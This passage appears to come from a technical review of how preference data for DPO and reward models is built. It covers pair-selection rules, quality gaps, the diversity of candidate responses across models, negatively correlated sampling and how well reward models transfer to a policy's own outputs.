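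Two of the other four rules are designed to find the best responses, so they often pair two excellent answers. Their average gaps were below 0.3, and their gains from DPO were at most 0.023. UltraFeedback's original method, which pairs the best of four random responses with a random one of the other three, had a gap of 0.9 and a gain of 0.036. The last rule has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. It had the widest gap, 3.3, but its gain of 0.111 was slightly smaller than those of DeltaQwen, DRTS and DeltaUCB. As in the Delta Learning experiments, wider gaps helped only up to a point.

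AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, inflates the differences because its scores changed much more than those on the other three benchmarks. Without it, the average gain is 0.083 for DRTS, 0.077 for DeltaQwen and 0.036 for random pairs. Large gaps still produce larger gains than random pairs, but DeltaQwen no longer comes first.

#### The best DPO data made the worst reward model

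DeltaQwen produced the best DPO average of the nine rules but the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other prompt sets, and DeltaQwen's reward model came last each time. They attribute its poor reward models to a lack of diversity, since every DeltaQwen pair comes from the same two models.

The source-only shortcut described earlier could produce the same result, since a reward model can match every DeltaQwen label by recognising the larger model's style. A policy trained with DPO doesn't have to judge other models' responses, so it may improve just by learning to write more like the better model and less like the worse one.

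The advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB for reward models is less certain than it appears in the table. When Melikidze and colleagues ran each rule five times with different random seeds, the average gains were 0.277 and 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 for random pairs. The main figures may be higher because the team tuned these rules' settings separately for DPO and reward models and picked the best benchmark results. For DPO, the average gains in the repeated runs were 0.114 and 0.101, still more than twice the gain from random pairs.

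#### The training method and the pool

The benefit of a large gap also depends on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues tried SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for response length and doesn't use a reference model. The gain was 0.166 with random pairs, 0.181 with DRTS and 0.145 with DeltaQwen. Repeated SimPO runs on a single dataset typically varied by 0.015, which is as large as DRTS's lead over random pairs, so DRTS had no clear advantage. Switching from DPO to SimPO on random pairs improved the average more than keeping DPO and switching to DRTS, although most of that improvement was again on AlpacaEval 2.

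DRTS worked badly without weak models in the pool. When it could choose only from the 15 largest models, the gain from DPO fell from 0.112 to 0.017. The gain was 0.073 with only the 15 smallest models, and 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest. Large models alone probably produced too few poor responses for the rule to reject. This result resembles the failure of the pairs from Qwen's largest models, where both responses were much better than the model being trained could write.

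These methods reduce labeling but not generation, because all 30 models have to answer a prompt before the rule can be applied. Generating the responses took about 600 hours of processor time. That may be worthwhile for a team that pays specialists to compare answers, but not for one with a cheap AI judge.

### Why a search for uncertain pairs can fail

InfoMax looks like the rule that information theory would recommend, yet for DPO it did worse than choosing at random. Part of the reason is how it measures uncertainty. It compares the highest and lowest win probabilities that the small reward model considers plausible:

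$$\text{width} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(g+u)}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{-(g-u)}}$$

Here $g$ is the predicted gap between the two scores and $u$ is how far that prediction could be off. If $u$ is 1 and the predicted gap is 0, the chance of winning could be anywhere from 27% to 73%, a range of 46 percentage points. If the predicted gap is 3, the chance is between 88% and 98%, a range of 10 points. When uncertainty about the scores is equal, InfoMax therefore picks the pair with the smaller predicted gap.

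InfoMax also favours unreliable models. The large models in the pool nearly always received high scores, so the small reward model predicted their scores with little uncertainty. Small, older models sometimes wrote a good answer but often failed, so their scores were harder to predict and InfoMax kept choosing them. Its preferred responses averaged only 3.67, the lowest of any rule. Bickford Smith and colleagues found a similar problem, in which a method for selecting informative examples tended to select obscure ones.

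The deeper problem is that InfoMax collects labels to inform a small reward model, while DPO uses them to train a separate policy. A label on two erratic responses may greatly improve the reward model's predictions for such responses, but DPO trains the policy only on the finished pairs, without the reward model or its uncertainty. If the preferred responses are mediocre and the rejected ones only slightly worse, the pairs provide a weak training signal that may not change the policy in a way that matters.

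If this explanation is right, InfoMax should do better when the goal is to train a reward model. It did with three of the four collections of prompts, where its reward models scored slightly higher than those trained on random pairs. With the fourth, the Tulu 3 prompts, they scored lower (a gain of 0.306 compared with 0.360). The theory of informative comparisons therefore still holds, but for DPO the uncertainty that matters is about how to improve the policy's responses, and a separate reward model's uncertainty is a poor substitute for it.

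Training with IPO, another variant of DPO, on InfoMax's data lowered the model's GSM8K score from 0.758 to almost zero. Training the same model with IPO on random pairs raised its score, so the method alone did not cause the drop.

### How much the preferred response matters

Pairs with a wider quality gap often have a better preferred response too, so an improvement that seems to come from the gap may come from the better response. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tried to separate the two effects. They used a reward model to score several responses to each prompt, built datasets with different combinations of preferred-response quality and gap size, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model on each.

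In their clearest test, they kept the preferred responses the same and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the average gap between the two from 1.92 to 3.54 on the reward model's scale raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.6 to 33.0. With a different, slightly worse set of preferred responses, widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the score from 28.4 to 29.2.

Changing the quality of the responses had a much larger effect than changing the gap. Improving the preferred responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 33.0 when the gap was about 3.5, and from 21.3 to 28.4 when it was about 1.4. The rejected responses also improved in these comparisons, to keep the gap constant, so the test shows the benefit of raising the quality of both responses together.

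Pan and colleagues also compared datasets with large and small gaps whose preferred responses were of roughly equal quality, and found gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points with the larger gap. The preferred responses in the large-gap data still scored 0.6 to 1.4 points higher, so some of those gains probably came from the better responses.

They explain the results with a formula for the policy that would minimise the DPO penalty:

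$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{preferred}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

The fraction compares how often a response $y$ appears among the preferred and the rejected responses to a prompt, assuming that preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently. If $y$ appears equally often in both, the DPO objective does not push its probability up or down. Once the rejected responses are clearly different from the preferred ones, making the rejected responses worse changes the fraction mainly for responses that were already rare among the preferred ones, so widening the gap eventually stops helping.

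Pan and colleagues take the formula to mean that the preferred responses limit how good the policy can become. That follows when $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, because the policy then copies the preferred responses exactly. But developers often set $\beta$ to around 0.1, which raises the fraction to the tenth power. If a kind of response is 1.5 times as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones, its probability then rises about 58-fold relative to responses that are equally common in both. DPO can therefore exaggerate a difference far beyond what the examples show, which is consistent with a model learning to write 81 headings from examples with two or three. The formula can't predict the number 81, because responses with that many headings appeared in neither group and the model had to generalise to them.

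### Moderate gaps and mixed sources

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, were more cautious about large gaps, finding that moderate ones worked best. They collected responses from 17 models, including the Tulu model they were going to train, and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score each response from 0 to 9. They then ran DPO on pairs with different score gaps. Pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 gave an average benchmark result 1.29 points higher than pairs that differed by 1, and 5.42 points higher than pairs that differed by 4 or more. He and colleagues suggest that labels on very close pairs are noisy, and that pairs with large gaps make the model overfit to obvious differences.

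They found a larger effect for absolute quality. They compared pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 with pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less, keeping the distribution of gaps the same. Training on the higher-scoring pairs gave an average score 9.35 points higher. This agrees with Pan and colleagues, although here too the rejected responses must have been better along with the preferred ones.

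When He and colleagues combined their recommendations one at a time, choosing moderate gaps added 0.45 points, choosing higher absolute scores added another 1.36, and mixing sources added another 0.65. The order may affect these figures, because the later steps have less to improve once a dataset has moderate gaps.

In the mixed-source data, each pair contained one response from the Tulu model and one from another model, and either could win. He and colleagues also tried fixing whether the Tulu response won or lost. The average on three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 23.4 when every preferred response came from the Tulu model, and to 15.9 when every rejected response did. They suspect that the trained model learned to recognise a response's source instead of its quality.

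In Geng and colleagues' data, too, every preferred response came from one source and every rejected response from another, but DPO still worked well, so this weakness is not always harmful. In He and colleagues' experiment, one of the sources was the model being trained, so in the worst case DPO steadily lowered the probability of the model's own writing. A later section covers this problem.

### Whether the results conflict

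All four studies trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model with DPO in their main experiments, so the starting model can't explain their disagreements. The studies differed in who scored the responses and in what stayed the same when the quality gap changed.

| Study | Source of scores | What stayed the same | Effect of a larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | GPT-4o, 1 to 5; model size for the labels | Prompts | Helps up to an average of about 0.55, then levels off |
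| Melikidze and colleagues | Qwen 3, 1 to 5 | Prompts and pool | Helps up to an average of about 1.6, then levels off |
| Pan and colleagues | A reward model, with no fixed range | Prompts and preferred responses, in the clearest test | Helps slightly |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 0 to 9 | Number of pairs | Helps up to 2 or 3 points, then hurts |

The gains level off at gaps of 0.55 and 1.6, but these numbers aren't directly comparable because the studies measured the gap differently. Geng and colleagues averaged the difference between two models across prompts, including those where the smaller model wrote the better answer. Under most of Melikidze and colleagues' rules, the judge decided which response was better, so nearly every gap was positive. Two equally good models would have an average gap of zero by the first method and a clearly positive one by the second. Neither number can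 serve as a target for a different dataset.

The disagreement over very large gaps is harder to explain. In He and colleagues' study, gaps became harmful at 4 points on a scale with a range of 9. DRTS had an average gap of 2.8 on a scale with a range of 4, which is proportionally much wider, and gave some of the best results. The judges may use their scales differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

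The choice of prompts may be part of the answer. Melikidze and colleagues used the same prompts under every rule, taking one pair from each. Selecting only pairs with a certain gap can change which prompts remain, since a prompt that all models answer well can't supply a gap of 4 points. He and colleagues found separately that prompts on which models received similar scores made better training data. Their large-gap data may therefore have had worse prompts. They don't report holding the quality of the preferred responses fixed in this test either, and they trained for one pass through the data, while Melikidze and colleagues trained for three.

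Pan and colleagues also seem to disagree with Geng and colleagues about how much the quality of the preferred response matters. Pan and colleagues found large benefits from better preferred responses, while Geng and colleagues found that the benefits mostly stopped once those responses matched the model's own level. Their choice of benchmarks explains some of this. Pan and colleagues saw their largest effects on AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose by 8.7 points in one comparison while GSM8K rose by only 0.7. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, so a change on AlpacaEval 2 counted for much less. The reward model used to choose Pan and colleagues' best responses may also give high scores to the same kinds of responses as the AI judge in AlpacaEval 2.

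For DPO, the studies are consistent with choosing a preferred response at least about as good as what the model already writes and a rejected one that is clearly worse. Making the rejected response even worse adds little, and the evidence is divided on whether it does harm. For reward models, pairs with a large quality gap drawn from the same two sources were a bad choice, and random pairs from a varied pool were hard to beat.

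None of the four studies tested this rule by training on human choices, and human labels could make a wide gap more or less useful. People are less reliable on close pairs, so a wide gap might help more than it does with an AI judge that gives the same score every time. But these studies measured the gaps with an AI model's scores. Melikidze and colleagues' judge matched human choices only 62.7% of the time on a set of AlpacaEval responses, so people may see little difference between two responses that the judge scores far apart.

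## Do several models give more varied candidates than one model?

Several models give more varied candidates than one model does, but the difference is often small. Models from different companies differ visibly in style but tend to offer the same ideas and express the same values. In one large study, asking a single model to write four different answers helped training more than collecting answers from 21 models.

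### Wording, content, style and values

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." The candidates could differ in several ways, and each needs its own measure.

| Kind of variety | How two replies might differ | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Healing takes time" or "grief fades slowly" | How many words and short phrases don't repeat across the responses |
| Content | A bereavement group or a letter to the person who died | Distance between embeddings |
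| Style | Warm paragraphs or a list of steps | Counts of words, headings and lists, or a classifier for tone |
| Values | Comfort from religious faith or secular reassurance | A person or an AI judge compares each reply with a description of the value |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, like the ones TaP's software used to sort responses into groups. Two texts with similar meanings have lists that point in nearly the same direction. Researchers average the similarity over all pairs in a set, or convert the similarities into an effective number of different responses. By the second measure, 16 identical responses count as one, and 16 completely unrelated ones count as 16.

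Variety in wording can rise while variety in content falls. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from Olmo 3, a family of open models, before and after its training as an assistant. On creative writing prompts, the version trained to reason rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a score for variety in wording, but the average distance between its responses' embeddings, which measures how much their content differs, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

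Embeddings can also miss disagreement. On PRISM's prompts, the same model's responses became far more alike by this measure, but a contradiction classifier still rated them as contradicting each other more than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was expressing a range of opinions or was just inconsistent.

### Why a higher temperature changes the words first

Temperature acts on one token at a time. Raising it from 1 to 2 replaces the odds between any two tokens with their square root. If a single token decides whether a reply is secular or religious, and the model picks the secular one 99 times for every religious one, the odds fall to about 10 to 1, and the chance of a religious reply rises from 1% to about 9%.

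The same change affects every other token. A word that had a 99% chance of being next is now replaced by another at least 9% of the time, so a reply of 200 similar tokens would contain, on average, at least 18 odd choices. The text becomes incoherent before the values change much. At moderate temperatures, the extra randomness mostly changes the wording, because a model can phrase the same advice in many ways.

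*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows this with two-sentence stories about a doctor. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the model's stories was fluent, but another broke down into invented words and fragments of computer code.

### Why preference training narrows a model's output

Part of the narrowing comes from the mathematics of RLHF and DPO. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers response $y$ to response $y'$. For the best possible policy under either method, Slocum and colleagues derive a result that one can write as:

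$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model writes $y$ and $y'$ equally often and 80% of annotators prefer $y$, the odds in its favor are 4 to 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the optimal policy reproduces those odds. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it raises them to the tenth power, as in Pan and colleagues' formula, and $y$ becomes about a million times as probable as $y'$. Even a mild preference of 55% to 45%, perhaps between two synonyms, becomes 88% to 12%. Actual training usually stops before this optimum, but it pushes the policy in that direction.

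Annotators' labels can narrow the responses further. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier evidence that annotators tend to favour conventional responses, which a model without assistant training already gives a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more labels from the same kind of annotators doesn't remove this bias.

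Other training stages besides preference training also reduce variety. Karouzos and colleagues tracked two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 through training: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through imitation training, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, but with different data. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the original model's distance, averaged over 15 kinds of task.

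| Version | Imitation training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think was trained on imitation data from only two teacher models and had lost most of its variety before DPO began. Instruct started from the imitation-trained version of Think, was trained further on examples from more sources, and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. The wider range of sources is one plausible explanation, but any further training might have restored some variety.

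Some of the lost variety was not useful to users. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct responses. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the narrowing remained. On short programming problems, only 38% remained, and the rest came from removing wrong answers. In creative writing, both trained versions beat the original model in more than 97% of comparisons by an AI judge.

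Narrowing also doesn't always happen. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, with some models and datasets, outputs vary more than the text they should resemble.

Developers can change the training objective to keep more variety. Slocum and colleagues split the usual penalty into two terms that can be adjusted separately, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the policy close to the reference model. Adjusting the variety term works like setting a temperature for whole responses instead of single tokens. In their tests on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, this method generally gave a better balance of variety and quality than raising the ordinary temperature. It beat standard DPO by 10% on the hardest school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, but DPO remained better on easy problems, where one good attempt is enough.

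### How similar different models' answers are

If training narrows each model's answers in a different way, the pooled answers of many models could still be varied. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with requests that have no single right answer. They collected about 26,000 from real chatbot logs and chose 100 for the main experiment. They had 25 models answer each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.

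Individual models often repeated themselves. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's 50 responses to a request was above 0.8, on an embedding scale where 1 means identical. Jiang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which keeps text coherent by excluding tokens much less probable than the most probable one. Even then, 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

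Responses from different models were almost as similar to each other as responses from a single model. The average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 and was highest for DeepSeek-V3 and a large Qwen model. When the 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their 1,250 responses formed two visible groups. The larger group described time as a river and the smaller one as a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe iPhone cases.

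In another test, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar responses to each request. On average, these came from about eight different models. All 50 would have come from one model if each model's responses were distinct from those of the others.

Any two answers about iPhone cases get higher similarity scores simply because they share a topic. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but that only shows how the scale works. Without a better baseline, such as 50 people answering the same request, it is hard to say how much repetition is excessive. The comparison between models doesn't depend on that baseline, and it suggests that adding a model usually adds a little variety in content.

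The classifier described earlier still identified the source of a response 97% of the time. Both results can be true if models differ mainly in style. An annotator choosing between two river metaphors can easily see that one is longer and has more bold text, but we can't tell from the choice whether they would have preferred a metaphor without a river.

### How well AI judges handle equally good answers

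Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human labels. For each of 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of responses. Most preference datasets have labels from only one to five people per item, too few to show whether an even split is typical. In this study, annotators often disagreed about which response was better, and on some pairs their answers were spread almost evenly over all the options.

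The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models and four AI judges. They also scored each response by the probability that each of 56 language models gave it. All three kinds of score followed human ratings less closely when people considered the responses similar in quality or when people disagreed strongly.

Some of that drop would occur with any judge, because removing the very good and very bad responses leaves human averages that lie close together, and random variation in them then affects the correlation more. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern with other ways of selecting the responses, but those don't remove this effect either. Whatever the cause, a developer who deliberately collects varied, equally good candidates is using AI judges in the cases where they are least able to replace people.

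### How much a second model adds

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, measured the benefit of a second model more directly. They asked 18 open models for lists of answers to open-ended requests, with a limit of 50 answers per request. A classifier removed answers that meant the same as an earlier one, and a reward model scored the rest. They define diversity coverage as the total score divided by the highest possible score for 50 different answers.

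| How the 50 answers were chosen | Requests from chatbot logs | Hand-picked requests |
|---|---|---|
| A random model for each request | 18.1% | 37.5% |
| The best single model overall | 23.8% | 47.0% |
| The best two models overall, 25 answers each | 25.6% | 45.6% |
| The best model for each request | 33.0% | 59.6% |

Splitting the budget between the two best models helped slightly on one set of requests and hurt slightly on the other. Choosing the best model for each request helped much more, because different models did best on different requests. That gain is an upper limit, since finding the best model this way requires generating and scoring every model's answers first. A program that Liu and colleagues trained to predict the best model for each request reached 26.3% on new requests from the chatbot logs, compared with 23.8% for the best single model.

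Coverage combines variety with quality, but a weak model can still score well if its answers are varied enough. The single model with the best coverage on requests from chatbot logs had only 1 billion parameters. On new requests, it gave about 43 different answers out of 50, while a randomly chosen model gave 28, but their average quality was higher. People usually choose among two to four responses, so a developer would probably prefer a few good alternatives to 43 mediocre ones.

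### What people prefer and what 21 models write

Unlike these two studies, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured values, using a survey of 15,000 people and a parallel test of 21 models. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples chosen to represent each country's adults.

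The researchers used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in international surveys of values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance.

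Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or for help talking to one's mother, and chose between four short responses to each. For three of the responses, the researchers instructed Llama 3.3 70B to vary the values, then selected one response from each end of a dimension and a balanced one. The fourth was Llama's default response. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, the balanced one 0.5 and the traditional or survival one 0. Each participant's position was their average score.

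People's scores were distributed similarly in every country, centred near the balanced point and spread widely in all directions. The 21 models then answered the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular or more expressive than the balanced response. In English, almost all the models' scores were in the secular and self-expression corner.

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English responses aligned with only 41% of human preference scores. This is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions, so the other 59% didn't necessarily dislike what the models wrote.

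Many people chose the default response: 61% of the time for Americans, 53% for Italians, 51% for the French, 45% for Brazilians and 35% for Indians, compared with 25% for random choice. The main analysis excludes these choices because the default usually leaned towards secular or self-expression values, so including it would have given people two options of that kind. When Zhang and colleagues included them, preferences shifted towards self-expression but remained balanced between traditional and secular values. Many people may have liked the default for reasons unrelated to values, for example because it sounded more natural.

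Leaving out those choices also makes people look more varied than they are. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions. If those prompts were split evenly, an American who chose the default 61% of the time had fewer than three scored choices per dimension. With so few choices, someone picking at random among the other three responses would typically score about 0.25 above or below the balanced point. Each model's score was an average over all the relevant prompts. The models' scores therefore had less random spread, so some of the apparent difference in variety between people and models is noise.

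In a test that didn't depend on the survey, Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from each model and checked whether at least one expressed a given value. They report that 60 to 80% of sets had no traditional response or no survival-oriented one. Averaged over all the models, 15% of sets had a response expressing traditional values and 30% had one expressing survival values, which implies that 85% and 70% lacked them. Changing the temperature didn't consistently help.

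The language of the prompt did make a difference. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less uniformly, and in Hindi some of them moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model stressed civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi.

### Negatively correlated sampling

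Ordinary sampling generates each candidate independently, so a rare kind of response doesn't become more likely when the other candidates are alike. If 4% of responses are traditional, four draws include at least one about 15% of the time. Raising that to 60% would take about 23 draws, and more if some prompts almost never produce a traditional response.

Negatively correlated sampling makes a response less likely to enter the set when a similar one is already there. Zhang and colleagues did this by prompting a model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model writes the four responses in sequence, so each one depends on those before it. TaP's clustering also reduces repetition, but it can only select from responses that some model has already written.

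With this instruction, average coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentioned neither. The responses also varied in other ways. When the prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", Llama's four independent responses all joked about procrastination or offered a break. With the new instruction, one response asked about the task and suggested breaking it into smaller steps, another recommended rest and meditation, and a third treated doing nothing as self-care.

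Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the extra variety improved training. They used 5,463 of PRISM's opening prompts and three sources of candidates: independent samples from Llama, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama. For each set, GPT-4o chose the response that best expressed a target value. They trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on these choices, and GPT-4o compared the trained models with the untrained ones on 608 other prompts. A win rate of 50% means training had no visible effect.

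The results for DPO with the smaller model are typical of the pattern.

| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models | One model, negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Across both models and all three training methods (imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning), the win rates averaged 53% with independent samples from one model, 56% with 21 models and 75% with negatively correlated samples. They ranged from 50% to 65% with 21 models and from 55% to 96% with negatively correlated samples, most of which Zhang and colleagues describe as around 70 to 90%.

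Adding 20 models raised the average win rate by about 3 points. The whole gain came from traditional and survival values, where the average rose from 52% to 59%. The larger pool evidently contained a few more responses of the rarer kinds.

Prompting for varied candidates also helped the model learn secular and self-expression values, even though ordinary responses already expressed them. This is probably because the ordinary candidates expressed these values about equally, so the preference labels carried little information about them.

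### How far the training result can be trusted

GPT-4o both labelled the training data and evaluated the trained models. This setup is reasonable for testing whether a model can learn a given judge's preferences, because the judge makes the same mistakes in both places, but it gives weaker evidence about human values. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o scored 86% for traditional versus secular values and 78% for survival versus self-expression. If GPT-4o relied on certain stock phrases when judging, a trained model could raise its win rate by learning those phrases.

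A model that has to produce four sets of values may also exaggerate them. One of Llama's responses to the procrastinator opened by saying that it came from someone who values productivity, which few chatbots would say unprompted. Exaggerated candidates are easier for a judge to label and for a model to learn from. When Zhang and colleagues later collected human choices, they told the model to avoid such opening phrases. The win rates also don't show whether the trained models were still helpful. In one DPO run, the model began counting or repeating itself until the researchers increased $\beta$.

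The comparison with 21 models is harder to interpret than the one with independent samples. PRISM's responses came from 2023 models with a limit of about 50 words, while the other two sets came from a newer Llama model closely related to the ones being trained. The 21-model data may therefore have done worse partly because of the models' age, the word limit or their distance from the trained models. Independent and negatively correlated samples came from the same Llama model, so the difference between 53% and 75% is better evidence for negatively correlated sampling.

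The reinforcement learning runs also used different penalties for different datasets, often weaker ones with the negatively correlated samples, but leaving those runs out doesn't change any of the three averages. The general improvement had one exception. When the researchers gave the smaller model ten example choices in its prompt instead of training it, its win rate for survival values was 43% with negatively correlated examples and 49% with examples from 21 models.

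Zhang and colleagues tested only two dimensions of values, which they chose partly because people differed on them in an earlier, smaller study. They consider their negative result, that ordinary candidates fail even on such broad differences, stronger than their evidence that negatively correlated sampling helps in general.

Two other 2026 studies are relevant to the method, though neither repeats the experiment. Liu and colleagues compared ways of prompting and found that asking for all the answers in a single prompt gave the most varied sets, but they measured whether the answers were distinct, not whether they expressed different values. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that developers can't recover lost variety through changes at the time of use alone. However, they tried to recover it by switching off the model's reasoning, and still sampled each response independently. A model may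 rarely express a view by default but still be able to write it on request.

### Human choices between prompted responses

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. In each one, an annotator chose among four candidates. The 3,603 annotators lived in the same five countries as the survey participants, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. PRISM has about 27,000 comparisons, almost all in English.

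Annotators first judged responses to prepared prompts and then wrote their own prompts, continuing each conversation for two to four turns. They followed their own opinions instead of a set of rules. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can tell disagreement between people from one annotator's carelessness. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so researchers can learn more about each person's tastes.

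All the candidates came from Llama 3.3. Using one model removes differences between companies' styles but limits the content to what that model can write. In the first turn, three responses were negatively correlated samples and the fourth was a default response written under a different instruction. A choice between the default and the others may therefore reflect how natural a response sounds as well as its values. In later turns, all four responses were negatively correlated samples.

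The prepared prompts avoided politics, health, hate speech and several other sensitive subjects, although annotators could raise religion or politics in their own prompts. Every annotator had to know some English, and those over 55 often needed help with the software by video call. The dataset includes smaller groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

The human labels could show whether the benefits found with GPT-4o also hold for people. In a direct test, the same annotators would judge independent and negatively correlated candidates for the same prompts, and researchers would then check which labels better predict the annotators' later choices.

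### Other ways to get varied candidates

In Verbalized Sampling, a closely related method, a developer asks a model for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, along with the probability of each, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Negatively correlated sampling aims to make the responses within each set differ, whereas Verbalized Sampling tries to recover the wider range of responses the model could give. A response to which the model assigns a low probability may still be missing from a set of four.

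*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists other approaches, including prompts in several languages and random strings of characters that push a model towards different answers. Its own method, MoDA, trains a model with special tokens that stand for different modes of answering. This takes more work than changing a prompt, but the developer doesn't have to rely on how the model interprets "diverse".

Developers can also add variety when they select pairs for training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps responses that are both good and rare, and another method that directly rewards novelty and surprise. These methods can preserve unusual responses that ordinary selection would discard, but they depend on a reliable score for quality. *Artificial Hivemind* found that such scores are less reliable among responses that people consider about equally good.

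Candidates can also come from people. *CommunityBench* (2026), a test of how well models match the preferences of different communities, takes its options from Reddit comments. Its software mixes popular and unpopular comments with different emotional tones, and rejects any comment whose embedding similarity to another in the set is 0.8 or higher. People wrote these comments for many different reasons, so the options avoid the shared habits of language models. But Reddit comments are rarely written as answers from an assistant, so preferences between them may not predict preferences between chatbot responses.

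## How close must candidates be to the output of the model being trained?

Responses from other models, or from people, can contain ideas, styles and values that the policy would rarely produce. But the labels are meant to improve the policy's own responses, and preferences between other writers' responses may not apply to those. A reward model trained on such labels may score the policy's responses inaccurately. DPO may instead adjust the probability of text that the policy would almost never produce.

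### When a reward model scores unfamiliar responses

The source-only reward model described earlier did well on pairs from different models but no better than chance on pairs from the same model. In reinforcement learning, all the responses a reward model scores come from one policy, the model being trained.

*Investigating on RLHF methodology* (Kutalev and Markoff, 2024) describes a reward model trained at SaluteDevices, a company in Moscow, on responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several Llama and Mistral models. When people compared pairs of responses from the company's own model, the reward model agreed with their choices only 56% of the time.

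Their results by task show what the reward model had learned. The table gives its accuracy separately for pairs where people preferred the longer response and pairs where they preferred the shorter one.

| Task | Other models' pairs, longer preferred | Other models' pairs, shorter preferred | Own model's pairs, longer preferred | Own model's pairs, shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 90.0% | 78.1% | 72.2% | 36.5% |
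| Summarising | 78.1% | 59.4% | 71.7% | 33.7% |
| Chat | 77.9% | 69.1% | 64.9% | 44.4% |
| Open questions | 78.5% | 68.8% | 53.8% | 50.0% |

Some decline is unsurprising, because two responses from one model are harder to tell apart. But careless or difficult human choices would move every figure towards 50%, so they don't explain accuracy of 34% to 37%. Accuracy that low means the reward model kept scoring the longer translation or summary higher when people preferred the shorter one. Kutalev and Markoff had tried to discourage this by balancing the training data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often. The reward model learned something besides length from other models' pairs, but little of it carried over to the company's own model.

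The policy also changes during training, so Meta kept collecting new labels for Llama 2. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant as another early example of this approach.

### Reward models and policies from different families

The model that a developer builds the reward model from also matters. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) created *RewardBench 2*, a test in which a reward model usually has to pick the one acceptable response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. They checked whether a high score predicts a good result in training.

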